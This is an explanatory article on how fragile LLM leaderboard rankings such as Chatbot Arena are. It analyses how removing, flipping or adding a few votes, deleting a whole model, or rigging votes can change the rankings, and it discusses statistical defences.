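Huang and colleagues also removed 1 per cent of each dataset at random, 100 times. The top model in the public Chatbot Arena votes stayed first in 77 of the 100 trials. When they removed only 0.1 per cent, it stayed first in 97 per cent of trials. In the other eight datasets, no random removal of 1 per cent changed the leader.

They present the ranking as stable under random removal but fragile under targeted removal. But for the two GPT-4 previews, the leader kept first place in only 77 per cent of the random trials, which is very low. Removing that many votes at random typically moves an estimate by only a tenth of its standard error, so the leader can change in 23 per cent of trials only if its lead is about 0.07 standard errors. An ordinary confidence interval would already have shown that the two models were tied.

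In the example of model A, which has 1,000 votes, the standard error of A's score is 1/√148.75, or 0.082. The standard error of the gap between two such models is about 0.116, so a gap of 0.07 standard errors is roughly 0.008. Removing two upsets, each of which moves the score by 0.0064, is enough to close it. The random and targeted tests therefore give consistent results on how close these two models were.

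The perfect survival rates elsewhere are also weaker evidence than they look. A lead of half a standard error is not statistically significant, but it would almost always survive the random removal of 1 per cent of the votes.

Chatbot Arena has also published rankings that account for sampling uncertainty. It used the bootstrap, drawing many new datasets at random from the recorded votes, with replacement, and refitting the scores each time to get a confidence interval for each model. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own, so several models could share first place.

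These rankings changed too. Removing 29 of the public's Chatbot Arena votes let another model join the group that shared first place. The same happened after removing 25 votes on Search Arena and 125 on Vision Arena. On WebDev Arena, removing 160 votes left the leader sharing first place instead of holding it alone. Removing 75 of the language model's Chatbot Arena votes instead pushed a model out of the group that shared first place. These changes differ from the earlier ones because another model can share first place as soon as two intervals overlap, which can be easier than making one model overtake another. This may be why Search Arena needed 25 removals here and 61 for a change of leader. Any rule with a cut-off will have models close to it, and removing a few votes can move them across.

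Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a much stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model must end up far enough ahead that the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlap. They chose one boundary in each ranking.

| Dataset | Boundary | Removals to reverse the order | Removals to separate the intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, public | 22nd and 23rd | 2 | 19 |
| Chatbot Arena, language model | 31st and 32nd | 1 | 31 |
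| Vision Arena | 14th and 15th | 4 | 43 |
| WebDev Arena | 12th and 13th | 3 | 342 |
| MT-bench, experts | 2nd and 3rd | 13 | 62 |

The 19 votes removed from Chatbot Arena are 0.03 per cent of the data, so even an apparently clear order can depend on very few votes when the analyst chooses which ones to remove. This is stronger evidence of fragility than the swap between the GPT-4 previews, because removing the 19 votes turns a near tie into a difference that looks real.

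The bootstrap treats votes as independent, although one person may cast many and may have unusual tastes. A removal test doesn't need that assumption, but it can't measure how likely any change is. An auditor could resample whole voters instead of single votes to see how much the intervals widen, if the data identify the voters.

### Choosing between models that are nearly tied

In MIT News, Broderick argues that if two or three votes decide which model ranks first, users can't assume that it will consistently outperform the others in practice. In a near tie, the scores already imply this. With a gap of 0.008, the Bradley–Terry model gives the leader a 50.2 per cent chance of winning a vote against the runner-up. By the leaderboard's measure, a company loses almost nothing on average by picking either model, and would do better to choose on price, speed or its own tests.

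The swap matters more to people who care which model ranks first. A developer can advertise a top rank, and a journalist can report that one company has overtaken another, even though the estimated quality of both models has hardly changed. More careful voting would not fix this, because the problem is reporting a rank without its uncertainty.

### What is known about the current leaderboard

The public's Chatbot Arena votes in these tests date from when GPT-4 previews led the ranking, so the counts don't apply to the current ranking. The site, now called Arena, has also changed its methods. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), LMArena replaced the bootstrap with a formula for the confidence intervals in July 2025. It has since published its ranking code, which can adjust for answer style and give more weight to votes on models with fewer comparisons.

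Arena now reports a unique rank for each model and a *rank spread*, the range from the best to the worst rank that the confidence intervals allow. Suppose three models have scores of 1,500, 1,497 and 1,480, each give or take 5 points. The first two intervals overlap, so both models have a spread of 1 to 2. The third interval is entirely below the other two, so that model has a spread of 3 to 3. A reader who looks at the spread would treat the first two models as tied and would not be surprised if removing a few votes swapped them.

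According to Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026, last updated on 30 April), a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard, and usually has more. Model A in the example has exactly 1,000. Its standard error of 0.082 is about 14 points on the displayed scale, so its 95 per cent interval extends about 28 points above and below its score.

Scores near the top are much closer together than that. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, report that only 50 points separated the first model from the fiftieth on 4 May. They put the first model's chance of beating the fiftieth at 53 per cent, but on their scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, a 50-point lead gives 57 per cent. A 50-point gap puts neighbouring models about one point apart on average. At that spacing, removing a single upset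 would move a new model with a record like A's by about one place, while a model with 10,000 such votes would need about ten removals to move as far.

The reweighting may increase the influence of some votes. Moondra and colleagues describe a version that divides each vote's weight by its model pair's share of the data. A vote on a pair with 0.1 per cent of the data then has ten times the weight of a vote on a pair with 1 per cent. This corrects for uneven sampling but makes the ranking depend more on pairs with few votes. Outsiders can test the method on public samples but can't audit the whole leaderboard, because Arena releases only a fraction of its data.

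### Voters who disagree

A change in who votes is more realistic than the artificial removal of the most damaging votes. Moondra and colleagues studied about 89,000 votes in 116 languages on 52 models, using data the site released in July 2025. They report that 72 per cent of the decisive votes cancel out, meaning that each can be matched with a vote by someone else for the other model of the same pair. Voters with identical tastes could also produce this figure. If everyone had the same 64 per cent chance of preferring one model, 36 votes in every 100 would go to the other model and cancel 36 of the other 64, for a total of 72 per cent.

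The comparison between languages is better evidence. When the researchers fitted separate rankings to different language families, the leading models' ranks differed from their overall ranks by 5 to 14 places on average. Grok 4 was in the top five overall but came last in the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. Models' scores also differed much more in the rankings by language than in the overall ranking, which the researchers interpreted as stronger agreement within each language.

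Some of that apparent agreement may be noise. Only groups with fewer than 50 votes were excluded, and 50 votes are very few for ranking 52 models. A model that wins all of its few votes gets an infinite score in an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, so small groups tend to produce large differences. Random groups of votes produced smaller differences, which suggests that language matters. A test on votes left out of the fit would show how much language matters.

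If the differences are real, the top model on a leaderboard could change because more voters joined from one country. An auditor could test this by removing or reweighting all the votes in one language and refitting the ranking. This test would be more informative about use elsewhere than removing the two worst votes, because the mix of voters could plausibly change in that way.

Chen and colleagues found no trend during 2024 in how often voters chose the stronger of two unchanged models, so time seems to matter less than language. The prompts and available models still change, so old votes may poorly reflect current use even if voters' tastes are stable.

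### Proposed improvements

Huang and colleagues suggest that leaderboards run the removal test before publishing results. They also suggest ways to collect better data. A leaderboard could ask voters how confident they are and use their answers to weight the votes in the fit. It could filter out prompts that don't distinguish between models and send specialised prompts to people with the right knowledge. It could also have moderators check the votes, and compare models separately on factual questions, creative writing and other kinds of task.

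They tested none of these. Confidence ratings might help if people who barely read the answers admit it, and the extra question might make someone notice a misclick. But a confident voter's choice of the lower-rated model would then count for more. If that vote's weight doubled while the others stayed the same, its influence would double too.

The largest prompt topics on Chatbot Arena include poetry and film recommendations, on which people may reasonably disagree. Replacing these prompts with difficult mathematics or programming would probably widen the gaps between models and make the ranking more robust. But it would also change what the ranking measures, so a user who wants help with a poem might learn less from it.

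## Rigged votes, flipped votes and the removal of whole models

Removing votes is only one way to change a ranking. An attacker can add votes, a voter can reverse a vote by clicking the wrong button, and a site that retires a model may delete thousands of votes at once. In May 2026, Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended influence scores to all of these changes. They studied the order of the whole list and the uncertainty of the scores as well as first place.

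### Why a flip does more than a removal

An influence score describes the effect of changing a vote's weight, so it covers both adding and removing a vote. A flip removes the recorded vote and adds the opposite one. Its total effect does not depend on the fitted probability that the recorded winner would win, as is also the case when flipping the label of a preference pair.

In the tally of 505 votes to 495, putting B first takes eleven removals, eleven extra votes for B, or six flips. The three changes are harder to compare when opponents differ in strength. An example is model A from the previous section, which has 500 votes against an equal opponent and 500 against a weak one, with the opponents' scores held fixed.

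| Change to A's record | Equal opponent | Weak opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a loss | +0.0034 | +0.0064 |
| Add a win | +0.0034 | +0.0003 |
| Turn a loss into a win | +0.0067 | +0.0067 |

The votes selected for removal tend to be upsets, as they were with the two GPT-4 previews. This isn't true of votes selected for flipping, because the effect of a flip depends on which models the vote compares and not on how surprising the verdict was.

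The leverage correction also depends on whether a vote is removed, added or flipped. For a vote with leverage h, the analyst still divides the score by 1 − h for a removal, but divides it by 1 + h for an addition. At a leverage of 0.1, adding a vote therefore has about 9 per cent less effect than the uncorrected score predicts. A flip needs no correction, because the curvature depends on which models were compared, not on which one won.

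### How many changes it takes to replace the leader

Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested several ways of adding comparisons. In the most restricted, the search chooses which two models to compare, but the higher-rated one always wins. In the least restricted, the search also chooses the winner. The table gives the smallest number of changes that replaced the leader. A dash means that the search found no way to replace the leader by changing up to 5 per cent of the data.

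| Dataset | Flips | Removals | Additions, favourite wins | Additions, either wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, public | 3 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, language model | 6 | 9 | 22 | 21 |
| NBA basketball | 15 | 24 | 77 | 55 |
| ATP tennis | 3 | 6 | – | 9 |
| WebDev Arena | 12 | 179 | – | – |
| Vision Arena | 25 | 50 | – | – |
| MT-bench, experts | 46 | 92 | – | – |

The paper calls the rankings with dashes robust, but some of the dashes are hard to believe. On MT-bench, 46 flips or 92 removals replace the leader. Flipping a vote means removing it and adding the opposite vote, so if the removal has about half the effect of the flip, the addition must have the other half. Roughly 92 additions should then be enough, well under the limit of about 168. A likely explanation is that the search uses each candidate vote only once. With six models, MT-bench has only 15 possible pairings,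 so the search would soon run out of useful votes to add.

The result also depends on which part of the ranking the auditor tests. With the public's Chatbot Arena votes, changing the top three took roughly 120 added votes when the favourite always won, but changing the top ten or twenty took only a few.

Separating the two models' confidence intervals took about 13 times as many changes on average as reversing their order, presumably counting only successful searches. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, flipping one vote reversed the order and flipping 12 separated the intervals. The procedure picks the boundary that is already closest to meeting the stricter requirement, so most other boundaries would probably need more changes.

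### Two removals or five?

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) needed fewer removals in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* than the later study did on four of the seven datasets. They needed two on the public's Chatbot Arena votes, where the later study needed five, and 18 on WebDev Arena, where it needed 179.

Different handling of ties doesn't seem to explain why the two methods' counts differ. Their current descriptions treat ties in the same way, and the counts also differ for basketball games, which have no ties. Ties may still affect the counts, since an earlier version of the drop-only study discarded them and had to remove nine Chatbot Arena votes instead of two.

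The selection procedures don't explain the gap either. Both teams add up the scores of individual votes and then refit. Oyarhoseini and colleagues try one removal, then two, and so on, for every pair of models that could change places, which should, if anything, find smaller sets. They also correct each score for leverage, but the leverages of Chatbot Arena's 57,477 votes add up to 63, one less than the number of models, so the average correction is about 0.1%.

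Replacing the leader on WebDev Arena took 15 times as many removals as flips, compared with 1.5 to 2 times as many in the other six datasets. With the earlier study's 18 removals, the ratio would be 1.5, in line with the others, so the count of 179 looks anomalous, either because the search went wrong or because the fit differed.

Huang and colleagues published the row numbers of the votes they removed, so anyone can look for the cause by deleting those rows and refitting the other team's ranking. If the leader changes, the later search missed a smaller set. If it doesn't, the two teams fitted different rankings. Oyarhoseini and colleagues don't report trying this, so the cause remains unknown.

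### The order of the whole list

Oyarhoseini and colleagues measure changes throughout a ranking with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings. The number of pairs of models in opposite orders is subtracted from the number in the same order, and this difference is divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and a ranking and its reverse have −1. With 64 models there are 2,016 pairs, so swapping two neighbours lowers τ from 1 to 0.999.

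Kendall's τ jumps whenever two models change places and stays constant in between, so its derivative is useless. The researchers therefore replace each pair's contribution of +1 or −1 with

tanh((θₐ − θᵦ) / T),

where model a was originally ahead of model b. This function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and the constant T sets how steeply. With T = 0.5, two models 0.05 apart contribute 0.10, and two models 2 apart contribute 0.999. A small change in the gap has over 700 times as much effect on the first pair's contribution as on the second's. The search therefore concentrates on models that are close together.

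Flipping 30 chosen votes from the public on Chatbot Arena lowered τ to about 0.985, which means that about 15 of the 2,016 pairs changed order. Removing 30 lowered it to about 0.994, or six pairs, and 30 random changes had almost no effect. So three flips can replace the leader, but 30 leave over 99 per cent of pairs in their original order. The tennis ranking changed much more. Thirty flips, which covered 11 per cent of all the matches, brought τ close to 0, so about half of the 45 pairs changed order.

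### Which votes reduce uncertainty

The same method can help a leaderboard decide which votes to collect. Oyarhoseini and colleagues approximate the variance of model i's score by

1 / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ),

where wᵢⱼ is the number of votes between models i and j, and pᵢⱼ is the fitted chance that i wins. For model A this gives 1/148.75, as before. A further vote against the equal opponent adds 0.25 to the sum, while one against the weak opponent adds only about 0.05.

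On Chatbot Arena, adding 25 chosen votes lowered the total variance of all the models by about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the change from removing or flipping the same number. Adding random votes raised it slightly. The researchers attribute the increase to less informative comparisons, but every added vote increases the total information if the scores stay the same. The refit must therefore have changed the scores, probably by spreading them apart, which made the existing votes less informative.

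In another test, adding 12 chosen votes narrowed one model's confidence interval by between 0.17 and 0.72 per cent, depending on the dataset, while adding random votes narrowed it by at most 0.08 per cent. On average, the chosen votes also did better than votes picked by a rule modelled on Chatbot Arena's sampling. The added votes were simulated, with the higher-rated model always winning, so real votes might help less.

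Oyarhoseini and colleagues also combine the tests into one robustness score per dataset, which they offer only as a rough summary. MT-bench scores 0.662 and the public's Chatbot Arena votes score 0.656, although replacing the leader takes 46 flips out of 3,355 votes on MT-bench and 3 out of 57,477 on Chatbot Arena. The separate results are more useful because the score is an average of three parts, and two of them are close to 1 for both datasets, which hides this difference. One of those two parts also counts a fall in uncertainty as a sign of fragility, although lower uncertainty is desirable in a leaderboard.

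### Removing a whole model

Deleting one model can change the order of two others. Suppose A won 60 of 100 votes against C, and B won 50 of 100 against C. A and B have only ten votes against each other, and B won six. The Bradley–Terry fit puts A ahead by about 0.27, because the 200 votes involving C outweigh the ten direct ones. If the site deletes C, only the ten direct votes remain, and B leads by 0.41.

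If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, deleting C would make the estimated gap between A and B less precise but wouldn't change the true gap. So if A and B swap places, the cause is either noise or something that one score per model can't represent, such as B having a style that people like when they compare it with A but not when they compare it with C.

Predicting the effect of deleting a model requires the influence of a whole group of votes, and adding up their separate scores isn't accurate enough for so large a group. Oyarhoseini and colleagues use two steps. The first adds up the gradients of all the votes that involve the model:

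θ⁽¹⁾ = θ̂ + H⁻¹ Σ gₙ.

The second is a Newton step on the remaining votes alone:

θ⁽²⁾ = θ⁽¹⁾ − H_R⁻¹ g_R,

where g_R and H_R are the total gradient and curvature of the remaining votes at θ⁽¹⁾. If the first step had landed exactly on the new fit, g_R would be zero and the second step would change nothing.

They used this estimate to rank the models in each dataset by their effect on τ. They then removed the top-ranked model and measured what happened to the others.

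| Dataset | Share of votes removed | Change in τ | Models or teams that moved | Largest move, in places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, public | 6.2% | −0.030 | 28 | 10 |
| Chatbot Arena, language model | 6.2% | −0.023 | 25 | 5 |
| NBA basketball | 0.5% | −0.053 | 27 | 13 |
| WebDev Arena | 23.2% | −0.091 | 5 | 2 |
| Vision Arena | 14.1% | −0.050 | 2 | 2 |
| ATP tennis | 24.1% | −0.167 | 2 | 2 |
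| MT-bench, experts | 30.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On Chatbot Arena, about 29 of the 1,953 pairs among the remaining 63 models changed order, or 1.5 per cent (τ = 0.970). The count of 28 models that moved overstates the change, because a single model that climbs ten places moves ten others down by one. MT-bench kept its order after losing nearly a third of its votes, but only five models remained, with fairly wide gaps between them.

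The best predictor of the effect of removing a model was its connectivity, the number of votes it takes part in. Across the datasets, the correlation was 0.41, so connectivity accounts for only about 17 per cent of the variation. Basketball is a clear exception, because the team whose removal mattered most had played in 0.5 per cent of the games, compared with 4 per cent for an average team. It may have linked teams that had seldom met, since the data cover the league's whole history. A site about to retire a model would do better to refit the ranking without it than to count its votes.

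### Retired models and "The Leaderboard Illusion"

These results partly quantify a concern that *The Leaderboard Illusion* raised in 2025. According to Oyarhoseini and colleagues, that study found that private testing, selective disclosure, uneven access to data and decisions about which models to include can all distort a leaderboard. Excluding some models can change which of the others appear better.

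The removal test imitates only one way a site can retire a model, which is to delete its votes. A site can also stop showing the model to voters but keep its old votes in the fit. Nothing changes immediately, but newer models are never matched against the retired one, so the comparison between old and new models comes to depend on whichever models have been matched against both.

Selective disclosure can distort a ranking even if every vote is honest. Suppose a developer privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, each with a record like A's, and publishes only the one with the highest score. Each score has a standard error of about 14 points, and the best of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value. The published version therefore starts with an undeserved lead of about 22 points, which shrinks as new votes come in. An auditor searching the published votes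 for influential ones would find nothing wrong, because the distortion comes from leaving out the other nine records.

### Removing a whole voter

Votes can also be grouped by voter, since one person can cast many. The two-step method would work for a voter as it does for a model, by summing over that voter's votes. Neither Oyarhoseini and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested this. Ghafouri and colleagues removed all the ratings by certain raters from a dataset of harm ratings, but they chose those raters for inconsistency and did not study a ranking.

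Such a test would be closer to how votes go wrong, since an attacker, or a judge who misunderstood the task, affects all the votes they cast. Judges on MT-bench cast about 58 votes each on average, so the 92 votes whose removal changed the leader are fewer than two average judges cast. But removing all the votes of two judges would probably have a much smaller effect, because some of those votes favour the leader and others its rival, so their effects partly cancel.

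For the public leaderboard, an auditor could group the votes in the August 2024 log by voter identifier, but several people may share a network address, and one person may use several.

### Votes cast to change the result

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the deliberate attack mentioned earlier, with a few hundred votes injected among 1.7 million. Three hundred would be 0.018 per cent of the total, close to the 0.016 per cent for the nine additions in the smaller Chatbot Arena dataset. The two rankings had different gaps at the top, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

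Huang, Nasr and colleagues showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) that attackers can consistently vote for or against a model even when its name is hidden from voters, because they can recognise it from its answers.

Min, Pang and colleagues also found that rigged votes can change a model's rank without involving that model. In the drop-only study, every removed vote involved at least one of the two models that changed places. These findings are compatible because a model's rank also depends on its rivals' scores. For example, a vote against the second-placed model can lift the third-placed model into second place, even though the vote involves only one of the two.

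Oyarhoseini and colleagues simulated an attacker who sees one pair of models at a time and can vote for either, call a tie or discard the pair. An attacker who chose by influence needed about 74 interventions on average to move a model across a chosen boundary, compared with 92 for the method of Min, Pang and colleagues. These figures don't directly show how much effort a real attack would take, because the simulated attacker had all the existing votes, knew both models' names and faced no defences, and each run stopped after 120 pairs.

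### Careless voters

Zhao, Rush and Goyal examined apathetic and arbitrary voters in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2025). Unlike an attacker, these voters don't favour any model, so in a contest between two models their random choices shrink the leader's margin but don't reverse it on average.

With more models, random votes can hurt some models more than others. Suppose 10 per cent of model A's voters choose at random. A still wins about 250 of its 500 votes against the equally strong opponent, but its expected wins over the weak one fall from 475 to 452.5. If the opponents' scores are held fixed, A's score drops by about 0.15, or 26 points on the displayed scale. A model that met only equally strong opponents would lose nothing. In a full refit, the weak opponent's score would rise, offsetting part of the error. Collecting more votes from the same population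 of voters would not remove the rest.

### Why influence doesn't identify a rigged vote

Suppose model A has been compared with a weak model 10,000 times and won 95 per cent of the votes, leaving the weak model with 500 honest votes. An attacker adds ten more votes for the weak model. All 510 votes have exactly the same influence on A's score, so an auditor who picks one of these influential votes at random has a 98 per cent chance of picking an honest one.

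A rigged vote can also have very little influence. If an attacker votes for a favourite that already had a 95 per cent chance of winning, the vote has a pull of only 0.05.

A vote's influence also depends on the auditor's question. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues looked for the votes that most affected the gap between the two GPT-4 previews, all of the top 20 involved at least one of those models. A question about two other models would produce a different list, even though any rigged votes would be the same.

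A voter's whole record is better evidence of rigging than any single vote. If a model meets 20 equal opponents, an honest voter with typical tastes has about a one-in-a-million chance of choosing it every time. If the model normally beats each opponent 95 per cent of the time, the chance is 36 per cent, so the same record would not be suspicious. The rigged votes that change a ranking most tend to be those that were unlikely under the fit, so an effective attacker leaves a more unusual record. However, an honest voter who likes one model's style may leave a similar record.

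### Defences

Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest treating a fragile result as a reason for caution rather than proof of bad data. Leaderboard operators could report such a result more conservatively, collect more votes on the models involved or delay the update.

Delay helps because, at a constant win rate, an attacker needs about twice as many rigged votes when there are twice as many honest ones. This makes a limit on votes per account more useful. With a limit of ten, an attacker needs only one account to cast nine votes but 30 accounts to cast 300. Neither measure protects a ranking from an attacker who can easily create accounts.

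Another option is to change the fitting rule. In *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions*, Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) began the study of Bradley–Terry rankings in which malicious participants corrupt some of the comparisons. Oyarhoseini and colleagues leave outlier-robust versions of the Bradley–Terry fit to future work. Such a fit might limit the damage when an attacker corrupts most of the votes on a few pairs of models, but it could do little about nine extra votes in a near tie, since nine honest voters might have cast the same votes.
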